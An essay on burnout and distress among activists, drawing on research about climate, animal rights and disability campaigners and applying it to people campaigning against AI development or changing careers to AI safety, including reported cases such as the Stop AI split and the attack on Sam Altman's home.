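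For *Burnout among disability activists in England*, Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues (2026) gave 134 disabled activists a standard burnout questionnaire. On scales from 0 to 100, the activists averaged 74 for exhaustion but only 49 for disengagement. Many of them live with the problem they campaign about, so they can't easily get away from it.

### What burned-out activists blame

In 2015, Chen and Gorski published a study of 22 social justice and human rights activists in the United States. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. They traced burnout partly to the activists' deep sensitivity to injustice and partly to the culture within their movements. Lord and colleagues note that some participants blamed their activism for serious illnesses, including cancer. Stress could plausibly cause panic attacks or migraines, but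 an interview can't establish that activism caused someone's cancer.

Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising (2019) studied the causes of burnout by interviewing 17 American animal rights activists. The sample included volunteers and paid staff (Simpson, 2019, *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist “Burnout”*). The activists gave three kinds of explanation: their own motives and psychology, the culture of their organisations, and infighting and marginalisation within the movement.

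Hoggett and Randall interviewed ten climate activists and six climate scientists about the emotional effects of their work. *Facing the Truth or Living a Lie* (Spash, 2018) summarises the path the activists described. After an exciting awakening to the issue, they became immersed in it, reached a crisis in which they felt overwhelmed or disillusioned, and then found a way to live with what they knew. One way out of the crisis was to use action as an antidote to despair. The PauseAI volunteer tells newcomers nearly the same thing, but these activists were already taking action when they reached the crisis.

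The scientists were less able to talk about their feelings, because their institutions valued rationality and excluded emotion. Some described colleagues who became absorbed in the excitement of the work and denied any responsibility beyond building models. Hoggett and Randall weren't measuring burnout, and people can have a crisis of meaning without being exhausted.

These studies and later ones agree fairly well about what causes burnout. One cause is the emotional weight of the issue. Hazel, one of the five Austrians in Lord and colleagues' study, had kept the worst facts about the climate at a distance before joining a movement, and then had to deal with them every day. Hazel also thought climate activism involved more pressure than other kinds because it had a deadline and the necessary changes were already 30 years late. A campaigner who expects dangerous AI within a few years could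 feel the same pressure.

Lord and colleagues disagree with Chen and Gorski about sensitivity. They point out that Maslach counts emotional detachment as a symptom of burnout, so caring less can't be the cure. They think the problem is a lack of boundaries between the person and the work.

Hostility from outside adds to the strain. A city threatened to sue Hazel and others for millions, and then someone set fire to a hut at a protest camp while people Hazel knew were inside. *Exhaustion, Adversity, and Repression* draws on more than 130 interviews with human rights activists in Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, and describes how repression and pressure from people close to the activists can leave them lastingly dispirited. Handing out flyers about AI is much safer. The PauseAI volunteer expected mockery and found that almost everyone was nice, so hostility probably matters less for leafleters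 than for people who risk arrest.

Activists also exhaust one another. Simpson reports that racist and sexist treatment inside animal rights groups contributed to burnout. Members of Extinction Rebellion Sweden fell out over tactics and over informal leaders, who emerged because the group had no formal ones. One former member told Eklöf and colleagues that the group had brought in outside mediators too late.

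The last cause is a culture in which rest looks like disloyalty, which Chen and Gorski call a culture of martyrdom. In another of their studies, summarised by The Society Pages, education activists felt guilty about looking after themselves or even mentioning burnout. Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry* reports that people in some animal rights circles took pride in burnout and discouraged time off. Hazel remembered activists bragging about how much they worked.

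This can happen without anyone ordering it. Another of the Austrians, Rose, said that activists set their own tasks and "nobody says 'that's enough'". A third, Sunny, hid how bad she felt, partly because she feared her colleagues would take on too much to spare her.

### How relief can turn into exhaustion

In VICE's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, Gorski said that whatever drives people into activism also seems to burn them out. The same thing may also bring them relief. For *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 young Californians who were or had been active in climate groups. Of these, 20 said that being in a group had reduced their climate anxiety, and 23 named burnout or overwork as an obstacle to staying, so at least eight said both.

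No study has followed newcomers from relief to burnout, so the steps between them have to come from what different activists remember.

A newcomer usually has a small job that somebody else has planned, such as handing out leaflets for an afternoon, and goes home feeling that they are no longer facing the problem alone. Beppo found that many people wanted to help but very few wanted to be in charge, so anyone reliable soon gets more to do. If 20 people share 200 hours of work a week, each does 10 hours. When five of them leave, the others have to do more than 13 hours each, which makes a sixth more likely to leave. One of the Californians described this cycle, and another had been leading two teams at once.

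Activists come to find their friends and sense of self within the group, which is much of what made joining feel good. This also makes limits hard to set, because turning down a task means letting friends down. An activist named Hazel was visibly overworked, and other activists offered to take tasks away. Hazel didn't want to hear it, because Hazel had come to define themselves "100 percent by what I do".

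Activists who have built their lives around a cause can take a setback as a personal failure, where a newcomer would see only a lost vote. Rose thought that she was bad when the work went badly, and after the eviction of a protest camp where she had spent a year, she felt that she had given up her whole life for nothing.

People respond to defeat in different ways. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* studied 419 Australians who had opposed same-sex marriage, before and after their side lost in 2017. Some gave up, others partly withdrew, and others became more committed.

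By this stage, activists have more to lose by leaving than they did at the start. Rose had missed a few months of meetings and felt that her friendships were gone, because she and the others had only ever talked about activism. She wanted to go back to see them, even though going back stressed her. Hazel rested for two months and then returned, partly for the same reason. In *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles*, Walgrave et al. (2006) surveyed people at anti-war protests in three countries and found that what long-term activists would lose by leaving was one of the stronger factors keeping them in a movement. A campaign's most regular members may therefore include some who would feel better if they felt able to leave.

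Rest may not bring much relief by then either. When Sunny lay on the couch, she thought about tasks she hadn't done. These memories may also help explain the odd result in Thompson and colleagues' study, where activists who grew more connected to others later had more climate distress.

Beppo burned out, but his exit was easier because others were ready to take over. He kept working despite his doubts until several people on his team could do his job, and the others thanked him when he left.

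### Comparing those who left with those who stayed

Burnout studies have the opposite bias from testimonials, which come from people who stayed in a movement. Lord and colleagues, for example, accepted only people who had needed to stop or cut back because of stress from activism. Such a sample can show what burnout is like, but not how common it is or what causes it. All five Austrians felt that the crisis was urgent, but their colleagues who never burned out may have felt that too.

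*Persistent Pacifism* draws on interviews with thirty peace activists who kept going, and lists an activist identity and a close bond with a group among the things that sustained them. Hazel and Rose also had both, and found it harder to stop because of them. Identity and friendship may simply keep people in activism, whether or not staying is good for them.

Castiglione and colleagues made a fairer comparison by interviewing both 18 activists who were still attending meetings and 17 who had left at least three months earlier. The table lists some of the obstacles to staying and how many people in each group mentioned each one.

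| Obstacle | Still active (of 18) | Left (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout or overwork | 14 (78%) | 9 (53%) |
| Disagreement with the group's strategy | 3 (17%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of community | 3 (17%) | 8 (47%) |
| Loss of hope about the climate | 1 (6%) | 6 (35%) |
| Conflict with other members | 0 (0%) | 5 (29%) |

Interviewees who had stayed mentioned burnout more often than those who had quit. Burnout is therefore more than an excuse for quitting, but it doesn't explain very well who quits. The most committed people may take on the most work, while others may leave over strategy or a quarrel before they burn out. With so few interviewees, though, several of the differences between the two groups could be due to chance, and none was statistically significant when the researchers grouped the answers into broader factors.

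The 13 current and 13 former Swedish activists in Eklöf and colleagues' study had similar doubts about whether their protests worked. Those who stayed tended to expect a struggle lasting decades, or felt that they had to act whatever the result. Some of those who left had joined expecting a short, intense effort. This pattern is worrying for activism about AI risk, because people who think the next three years are decisive have a good argument for that kind of effort, but will have planned badly if the decisive period lasts ten years.

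Both comparisons rely on memory and found former activists partly through people who still knew them, so they probably missed anyone who had cut all ties. A longitudinal study by Cohen-Eick and colleagues, which Eklöf and colleagues cite, avoids the problem of memory. It found that people were more likely to stay in a movement if they didn't feel exhausted by it and thought it was close to its goal.

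### No usable rate

Nobody knows what share of activists burn out. Lord and colleagues repeat an estimate of 50–60%, but their source is an interview study of 14 education activists, which could not have measured a rate. In a survey of human rights advocates, OpenGlobalRights' *Evidence of trauma* found burnout in 19% of respondents and depression in 15%. The survey was voluntary, and its organisers say the sample wasn't representative.

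The disability survey is the best recent attempt to measure burnout, but it doesn't establish a rate either. About a third of respondents called themselves very or extremely burnt out, and only 11% said they were not burnt out at all. But people chose whether to answer, and exhausted activists might have been especially keen to take part or too tired to do so. The questionnaire also has no agreed cutoff score for burnout. Over 40% of respondents had a condition that limits their energy, so activism can't be the only cause of their exhaustion. Of the 119 who felt at all burnt out, 76 gave more than one cause, such as activism and home life.

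Adwan-Kamara and colleagues also surveyed people only once. To get a usable burnout rate, researchers would need to enrol activists when they join, measure all three of Maslach's dimensions every few months, and keep track of those who leave.

### What groups do about it

Activist organisations have written a good deal of advice on burnout. Amnesty International's *Caring for you so you can care for others* (2019) tells campaigners that burnout is a matter of degree and asks them to watch for signs of it in themselves and their friends. CANVAS, which trains nonviolent activists, surveyed 44 of them in 14 countries for *Rest as Rebellion* (2025), a guide whose title directly answers the culture of martyrdom by presenting rest as part of the struggle.

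Dallas Rising, a co-author of the animal rights study who had burned out herself, thinks groups rely too much on self-care. In *Why Burnout Matters*, she asks members to notice when one person is doing more than the others, offer help, and train people in each other's jobs so that they are able to help. These steps suit the causes of burnout better than a meditation app does, because an individual can't fix a shortage of people or a group's habit of bragging about overwork.

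Extinction Rebellion Sweden started meetings with a round in which everyone said how they were. Current members told Eklöf and colleagues that these check-ins made it easier to admit to being overloaded and to refuse tasks. But the check-ins were evidently not enough for everyone, since other members had left the organisation.

Lord and colleagues say that there are few evaluations of burnout programmes, for activists or anyone else. They cite research by Gorski in which mindfulness helped activists' mental health, although he still called on leaders to change the culture of their movements. They also cite a study in which knowing about self-care wasn't enough to protect the mental health of queer student activists of colour.

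In the Californian interviews, seven of the 17 activists who had left said that self-care had helped them stay as long as they did, compared with two of the 18 who were still active. For taking breaks, the figures were six and two. This is probably because people who were already struggling rested more, not because rest drove people out.

A large movement could fairly easily get better evidence on whether limiting leadership terms reduces burnout. If it had 40 local groups, it could pick 20 at random, limit every leadership role in them to six months, and compare exhaustion and departures between the two halves after a year.

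### Asking the distressed to do the work

Even if groups learned to prevent burnout, it might be unfair to prescribe activism to frightened people. The clinical psychologist Marc Williams raises this problem in *Climate distress and social identity* (2023). People who are more distressed about the climate already tend to do more about it. If therapists and campaigners respond to distress by urging action, they ask even more of the people who are suffering most, many of them young. Williams cites earlier work that likens climate activism to a "minority tax", because certain groups, such as young people, carry the burden of acting. Activism can also bring hopelessness, burnout and ridicule.

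When Sunny talked to people outside her movement, they often thanked her and told her how important her work was, but didn't ask how they could join in. This made her angry, because she thought it was convenient for them to leave the work to others.

Many young people want to act, and it would be patronising to conclude that they should stay out of campaigns. The Californians, whose average age was 24, often said they had gained friends, skills and a sense of meaning. Williams thinks action can reduce isolation and build confidence in what a group can do, and he asks therapists to discuss the costs along with the benefits. But he objects to expecting a person to act because they are distressed.

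The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A 16-year-old who is terrified of extinction can't vote, has little money, and has less influence over AI companies than almost any adult who might advise them. If they are told that campaigning will cure their fear and the fear remains, they may conclude that they haven't done enough. Williams thinks therapists should acknowledge their own responsibility to engage with the climate crisis. Similarly, an adult who suggests that a frightened teenager write to a legislator about AI could also write a letter themselves, and make clear that the teenager is free to say no.

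## What is known about people who campaign against AI development

Nobody seems to have published a study that measured distress in AI activists before and after they joined a campaign. The closest may be an anonymous questionnaire on emotions, stress and mental health that García (2024), in *Survey*, offered to advocates, researchers, developers and other people worried about where AI is heading. It grouped activists with people who build AI and reached them after they had become involved, so the answers could not show how joining a campaign affected anyone.

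*Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with experts who signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It covers their reasons for signing, not their distress. Signatories could say separately whether they thought a moratorium was necessary and whether they thought one would happen. That separation would be worth copying in research on distress, because two activists who agree that a moratorium is necessary but disagree about whether it will happen might feel very different after the same protest.

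The rest of the evidence comes from news reports and activists' own writing. These are useful for learning what campaigners do, but they are a poor guide to how most campaigners feel, because journalists look for people with striking stories.

### What campaigners do

Much of the work is ordinary campaigning. PauseAI lists a candlelit vigil at the UN headquarters in New York, a three-day picket near OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, small grants for members' projects, and a guide to organising a protest, which it describes as "not very hard". According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter held two conferences in a year, arranged another in the European Parliament, and wrote an open letter that 63 UK politicians signed. People who dislike crowds can help in other ways. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for a London march in December 2026, also invites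 people to help with outreach, music, film, fundraising or technology.

PauseAI doesn't let volunteers break the law or obstruct anyone, and it counts property damage as violence. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says its protesters stand in one place and perhaps give a speech, without stopping anyone from getting to work.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. In 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent worldwide ban. The group took ideas from Gene Sharp's 1973 book on nonviolent action, whose methods include sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment.

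These activities make very different demands on a frightened person. The table is a rough comparison, and the legal risks vary by country.

| Activity | Time | Legal risk | Company | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a legislator | An hour or two | None | Usually none | Perhaps a reply |
| Meeting with a legislator | Days of preparation | None | A few colleagues | The legislator's reaction, occasionally a bill |
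| Leafleting | An afternoon | Very low | One or two volunteers, many strangers | An empty bag, some conversations |
| Lawful protest | Hours, or weeks for organisers | Low | From two dozen people to about 1,000 | Turnout, sometimes press coverage |
| Blockade | Hours, then months of court dates | Arrest, trial, jail | A small, close group | Disruption, sometimes press coverage |
| Hunger strike | Days or weeks | Depends on the place, but dangerous to health | Sometimes none | Press coverage, and whether the company responds |

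The legal consequences of a blockade can last much longer than the blockade. Police arrested Kirchner in February 2025 for blocking doors at an OpenAI office, and he still had a hearing to attend that November. Another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial the year after a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters and received a jail sentence. She told Gazetteer SF that she was disappointed in humans but undeterred, and would keep organising during her days in jail (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). A court case might keep AI risk on a less determined person's mind when they badly needed a rest from it. In Klar and Kasser's surveys, activism that risked arrest or injury had no consistent link to wellbeing.

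Taking a bigger risk doesn't guarantee more attention either. Stop AI made national headlines in November 2025, when a member of its defence team served Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the group's press conference for Kaufmyn's trial, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice she had received from the court, and thought many people were probably watching the livestream.

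### Protests in late 2026

A newcomer's impression of the movement depends largely on which protest they attend. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, a similar number protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). A protester there could see it as a small gathering or as part of a national event.

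A month later, a PauseAI rally for a moratorium drew about 1,000 people, and on 5 December hundreds marched through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). This is fast growth, since about a year before *One year of PauseAI UK* appeared, the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people and its organiser was running the chapter largely alone. It has since gained a deputy director, and volunteers have started their own local groups.

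Many of these protesters came for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Pull The Plug, which organised the London march with Extinction Rebellion, objects to misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and offered marchers separate blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups. One sign outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

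A broad coalition has more influence, so its members have more reason to feel that they are making progress. But people who are frightened of extinction may not find the companionship they want there. One of the British climate activists found it calming to be in a group where nobody had to argue about the problem. At a march about AI's water use and copyright, someone who expects AI to kill everyone may have to argue for that view, and perhaps feel as alone as they did at home.

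Irreplaceable is unusual because its stated purpose mentions feelings. KQED reports that it started in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation. Expressing anxiety is a more modest goal than relieving it. Among the IVF patients Terry and Hynes studied, expressing feelings was associated with better adjustment, but those women were talking about a loss that had already happened, and protesting outside an office may not have the same effect.

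### People who rearranged their lives

Benjamin Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, and now co-leads PauseAI's German branch. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, he thought a machine more intelligent than people was possible but at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it.

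About two years ago, Schmidt was studying AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, when the danger of AI suddenly seemed close to him. He also noticed how few people seemed interested in where AI development was leading. In September 2026, PauseAI held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany, days after the heads of large AI companies had warned about superintelligence.

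In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, both of Schmidt's appraisals changed: he saw the threat as closer, and he no longer thought he could count on others to handle it. This explains why he would act, but not whether acting has made the danger easier to live with. He might be calmer than he was as a doctoral student, or he might be more useful but no calmer.

Laiba Rehman's story is more directly about distress. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how she lost her religious faith while studying astrophysics at the University of Leicester and became consumed by the thought that she and everyone she loved had only one life. She began learning biology, hoping to extend human lives, but then became convinced that AI could end them all first, perhaps within two years. She has put her degree on hold and now writes about AI safety and volunteers for PauseAI. She has handed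 out leaflets, run media campaigns, given talks and helped to organise an emergency protest after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about extinction.

Rehman still cries about AI risk a few times a week, although she has done nearly everything a recruiter could suggest. Her case is hard to reconcile with the idea that action is an antidote to distress, if that means a cure. Action may still have eased her distress, since she may have cried every day before she joined. She also believes there is still time to change course, which she might not believe if she had not joined.

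Meindertsma has at least described his feelings at two different times. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023) in *SAFETY FIRST*, a profile from the year he started the group. In his later conversation with Ivanov, he spoke of the crying in the past tense. He got better while campaigning, which fits the slogan, but he might have done so with time anyway.

Rehman can go back to Leicester if her forecast turns out wrong, but returning to a doctorate after giving it up is usually harder. People who make such decisions while very frightened could reasonably prefer reversible ones, at least for the first year, because they don't yet know whether campaigning will suit them.

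### Elmore's "long war"

Elmore thinks many activists make themselves miserable needlessly. They try to keep the urgency of the danger in mind at all times and refuse to live normally while it lasts, as though that helped fight it. She calls this a delusion, because feeling terrible doesn't lower the risk. She also says that if the world does end, it won't be the fault of the people who tried to prevent it.

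Elmore also thinks panic makes activists less effective. In her view, they mistake urgency for seriousness, so when one of them calms down, the others try to draw that person back into panic. They move between short projects that achieve little and never stay with a plan long enough for it to work. Newcomers to PauseAI US often become frustrated with protests, which need a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather make a viral video, which they could do alone in a couple of weeks, although Elmore thinks it would probably achieve much less. When she defends a strategy that takes three to six years longer than theirs and brings benefits along the way, some tell her that she isn't taking the problem seriously.

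Elmore suspects that some people repeat "three years" to themselves because it limits how long they have to suffer, since by then they will either have won or be dead. She finds it awful that people can become so burned out that they start to see an upside to dying. She wants PauseAI US to be a place where people support one another through a "long war" while leading good lives.

One reader asked whether this meant that nobody should work on scenarios in which catastrophe comes soonest. If AI will kill everyone within three years, a campaign that needs six is useless, however sane its members are. Elmore asked in reply whether people were actually working on those scenarios, or just panicking and talking themselves out of real work because it would take too long. She added that if nothing useful could be done within three years, which she wasn't asserting, people should stop wasting time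 on the short scenarios and do things that take longer.

The reply is sound but limited. Even someone who thinks the end is probably near has some reason to plan for the case where it isn't. Suppose a viral video has a 1% chance of making the difference, whenever the crucial moment comes, while a local group has a 0.5% chance if that moment comes within three years and a 10% chance if it comes later. Someone who is 80% sure it will come within three years should still build the group, because its overall chance is 2.4%. They should make the video only if they are more than about 95% sure.

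But the answer depends on how good the quick project is. If it had a 5% chance in the short scenario and 1% in the long one, the same person should choose it, because its overall chance would be 4.2%, against 2.4% for the alternative. Elmore assumes in her reply that the quick projects she sees are mostly bad. She may well be right about those, but some fast work is useful, and the emergency protest that Rehman helped to organise could hardly have waited three years. That protest was probably easier to organise because PauseAI already existed, so the two kinds of work don't always compete.

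In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026), who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, thinks that the window for slowing AI is probably short, that too few people are acting on that, and that extra money would be useful within weeks. But Gates also says that grassroots work takes time, and that organisations short of money can develop a scarcity mindset and miss chances to do something ambitious. This complicates Elmore's account, because a group may move between small projects because it lacks funds, rather than because its members are panicking.

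Elmore bases her account of why people panic on watching volunteers, and nobody has tested it. She runs an organisation that needs patient members, so she has a reason to prefer them, but she also has a lot of experience with impatient ones. The interviews with Swedish climate activists offer some support for her account, since those who stayed tended to expect a long struggle.

Elmore's advice differs from the PauseAI volunteer's slogan, although she and the volunteer are in the same movement. She thinks some people rush into action to avoid taking in the danger, because they fear that taking it in would make them stop fighting. Such people might do better to slow down first.

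People who campaign against AI may also find it harder to keep their cause separate from ordinary life than other campaigners do. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) reports a survey for King's College London in which 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Unlike antinuclear campaigners, who could go to work without encountering a nuclear weapon, AI campaigners may find a chatbot in their spreadsheet software.

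### The hunger strikes of 2025

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair near the entrance of Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. Morgan (2026) describes him in *Inside the AI resistance* sitting alone beside a chalkboard that called on the company to stop the race to general intelligence. His strike wasn't the only one. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that Stop AI's organisers had coordinated hunger strikes outside the offices of various AI companies.

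Reichstadter's history suggests caution about treating a hunger strike as a sign of desperation. In 2022, according to Goldman, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He was using drastic tactics before he used them against AI companies, so they may reflect how he thinks protest works more than how frightened he was.

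A hunger strike can't work as a way of coping for long, because it harms the body within weeks. Hunger also affects mood on its own, so if a striker felt worse after ten days, nobody could tell whether the protest or the lack of food was responsible. The outcome also depends on a company that can wait for the striker to stop.

In early December 2025, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. By the end of that year, he was no longer in Stop AI. Morgan says Reichstadter left, while Stop AI says it removed him.

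### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

Most of what the public knows about Kirchner's last days with Stop AI comes from other members who spoke to The Atlantic. The magazine couldn't reach Kirchner, so his side is missing.

Kirchner, who was 27, had often publicly committed himself to nonviolence, and his friends say they believed him. They also say that he could be hotheaded, and that he seemed to be under strain from his belief that AI would almost certainly end human life soon. He often talked about the possibility of it killing his sister. A colleague named Sorgen sometimes urged him to take a breath. She sympathised, because as a young woman she had protested against nuclear weapons and had sunk into a deep depression when people were indifferent.

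On 28 October 2025, Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall as their leader. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did, and thinks this left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". On 16 November, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting after a disagreement about the wording for a demonstration. Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening to demand access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. The next morning, by Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic but exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and said he had given up on nonviolence.

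Stop AI expelled Kirchner. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the group said that Hall had feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, and that it had told the police. When Kirchner missed his court hearing, members went to his apartment and found it unlocked and empty. They contacted the police again and warned AI companies.

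On Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place, after callers told the police that he had threatened to go there and murder people. Wilkins noted at the time that it was unclear whether Kirchner had made the threats. Kirchner went missing, leaving behind his laptop and phone but taking his bicycle, and two of his former colleagues thought he was probably camping. Friends searched for him every day. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the case.

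City Journal published an opinion piece arguing that the fringes of the movement supply a moral rationale for violence, but it praised Stop AI for publicising Kirchner's disappearance and alerting the police. One of the group's advisers wrote that he felt responsible for not having seen that Kirchner could act out to this extent.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

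His known ties to activist groups were online and fairly slight. PauseAI told Goldman that he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, about one every three weeks. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. Elmore pointed out that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising and that he had never held an official role.

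Several months before the attack, he had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about a firebombing instead. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members now felt anxious about being associated with the attack. It had therefore given some of the movement's most committed people a new source of distress, unrelated to the danger of AI. Sizemore thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

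Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that another organisation in the movement had already parted ways with the podcaster John Sherman, soon after learning of his earlier remark that burning down AI labs would be the "proper reaction" to the risks.

### Three readings of the same facts

Some observers think that activism makes distress worse. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that young, anxious followers in search of a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt makes a similar case. On this view, Kirchner spent his days among people who kept telling one another that the end was near, and each failed protest made peaceful methods look more hopeless.

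Sizemore's remark implies instead that activism usually gives fear a safe outlet but sometimes fails to contain it. Kirchner's colleagues told him to slow down, and some of them seem to have cared about him deeply, but this wasn't enough. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gives the idea some support. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns about technology can fuel resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign for regulation.

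Activism may also have been incidental. A person who is already close to violence and frightened of AI is likely to look up groups that talk about AI, just as they might read books about it. Moreno-Gama's 34 messages fit this explanation well, but they also fit the possibility that two years of reading other people's messages changed him. Kirchner's quarrel was about wording, leadership and money, which people fight over in all kinds of organisations.

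Nobody can tell from the cases alone which of these readings is right, because each depends on what would have happened otherwise. Kirchner might have been calmer if he had never joined a campaign, or he might have reached the same point earlier, with no one to notice. News reports are also not enough to diagnose either man.

News coverage of such cases also can't show whether activism makes violence more or less likely. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 very frightened people would turn violent if left alone, and that joining a campaign cuts this to 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such activists, the campaign prevents one attack, which goes unreported, and one attack still happens. Reporters find the attacker's old messages in the campaign's chat server, and activism looks like the cause. The coverage would be the same if joining had instead doubled the risk from 0.5 to 1 in 10,000.

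Violence is also a bad measure of distress. Rehman, for example, cries several times a week but campaigns by handing out leaflets. Nearly all people frightened by AI are unlike Kirchner, and treating Kirchner as typical might make it harder for them to tell anyone how they feel.

Groups still have to decide how to treat members who worry them, without knowing which interpretation is right. Stop AI's rule against talk of violence kept such talk off its forum, and a group that wants to stay peaceful could hardly do without one. But Moreno-Gama went quiet once he heard about the rule, so nobody there could find out what he was thinking. A moderator could enforce the same rule and also privately ask whether the person is all right.

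## Changing career to work on AI safety

Someone who has changed careers to work on AI safety can't stop as easily as a volunteer, who can skip the next protest without losing income if campaigning makes them feel worse. They also spend forty hours a week on this way of coping instead of two or three, and a job differs from volunteering in several other ways.

### What a job changes

Someone who works on AI safety full-time gets fewer breaks from thinking about it than a chemistry teacher who volunteers on Tuesday evenings. A researcher who tests whether AI systems deceive their users thinks about deception all day, and probably has lunch with people who do the same. Greenberg, who lives in New York, told 80,000 Hours that he has sometimes been shocked on visits to the San Francisco Bay Area because he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at social events.

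A job in AI safety also makes a person's income depend on the danger. If a volunteer comes to believe that AI is safer than they thought, they can simply be relieved, but a safety researcher might have to find other work and so could find the good news unwelcome.

Their sense of identity may also be at stake. Rodriguez said that these topics are part of her identity, and suspects that this makes disagreements about them harder than her family's disagreements over climate change. Therapists told her that some patients could no longer relate well to close friends who disagreed with them about AI, for example over whether safety work at a company like OpenAI makes the danger worse.

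Career changers nearly always lose something if they return to their old field. An accountant who spends two years retraining as a machine learning engineer has missed two years of promotions and may have trouble explaining the gap to an accounting firm. Volunteers sometimes face similar losses, as Schmidt did when he gave up his doctorate.

A job in AI safety can give a person more control than activism does. A leafleter rarely learns whether a leaflet changed anything, while an engineer who finds a way to trick an AI system into helping with a cyberattack may see the company fix it within a week. The engineer should therefore find acting more comforting, according to the goodness-of-fit hypothesis. But the engineer controls only that one fix, and has hardly more control than the leafleter over whether AI causes a catastrophe.

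### From an early high to overwork and collapse

Before the interview, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They said their clients' difficulties tend to come in a certain order.

At first, many people feel a high, as Rodriguez did. She felt that she had learned something important and true that few others took seriously, and that she had a chance to help. She also found the ideas fascinating, almost like good science fiction. Greenberg thinks this high is very common because people are drawn to special knowledge, a meaningful task and a community that shares both. If he is right, someone three months into an AI safety job could sincerely report that the work had cured their despair, but say otherwise three years later.

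After the high, some people enter what Rodriguez called a chronic, low-grade emergency state. They check news sites and social media compulsively and feel that they can't slow down when the world is in danger. Greenberg said that this vigilance prepares the body for drastic action and does harm if it never stops. He pointed out that Olympic athletes rest even if they care only about winning.

Rodriguez was still drawn to the idea that constant fear is the right response to a danger this large. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, in which a person has a dial that sets how much fear they feel. Rodriguez said she would turn hers far down, but not to zero. Burns devised the exercise because patients sometimes resist treatment when they think the therapist wants to remove the feeling completely. A frightened AI researcher could easily have the same worry.

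The therapists said that chronic stress can become burnout as people stay in the work longer. Some people alternate between extremes, like the survey respondent who described swinging from "frantic and anxious" overwork to exhaustion and procrastination. Others lose hope when the problem turns out to be harder than they had expected. Rodriguez deals with this by considering three possibilities separately. For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, a 40% chance that it was never going to happen, and a 20% chance that the outcome depends on people's work. Rodriguez feels sad about the first possibility and acts as if the third is true.

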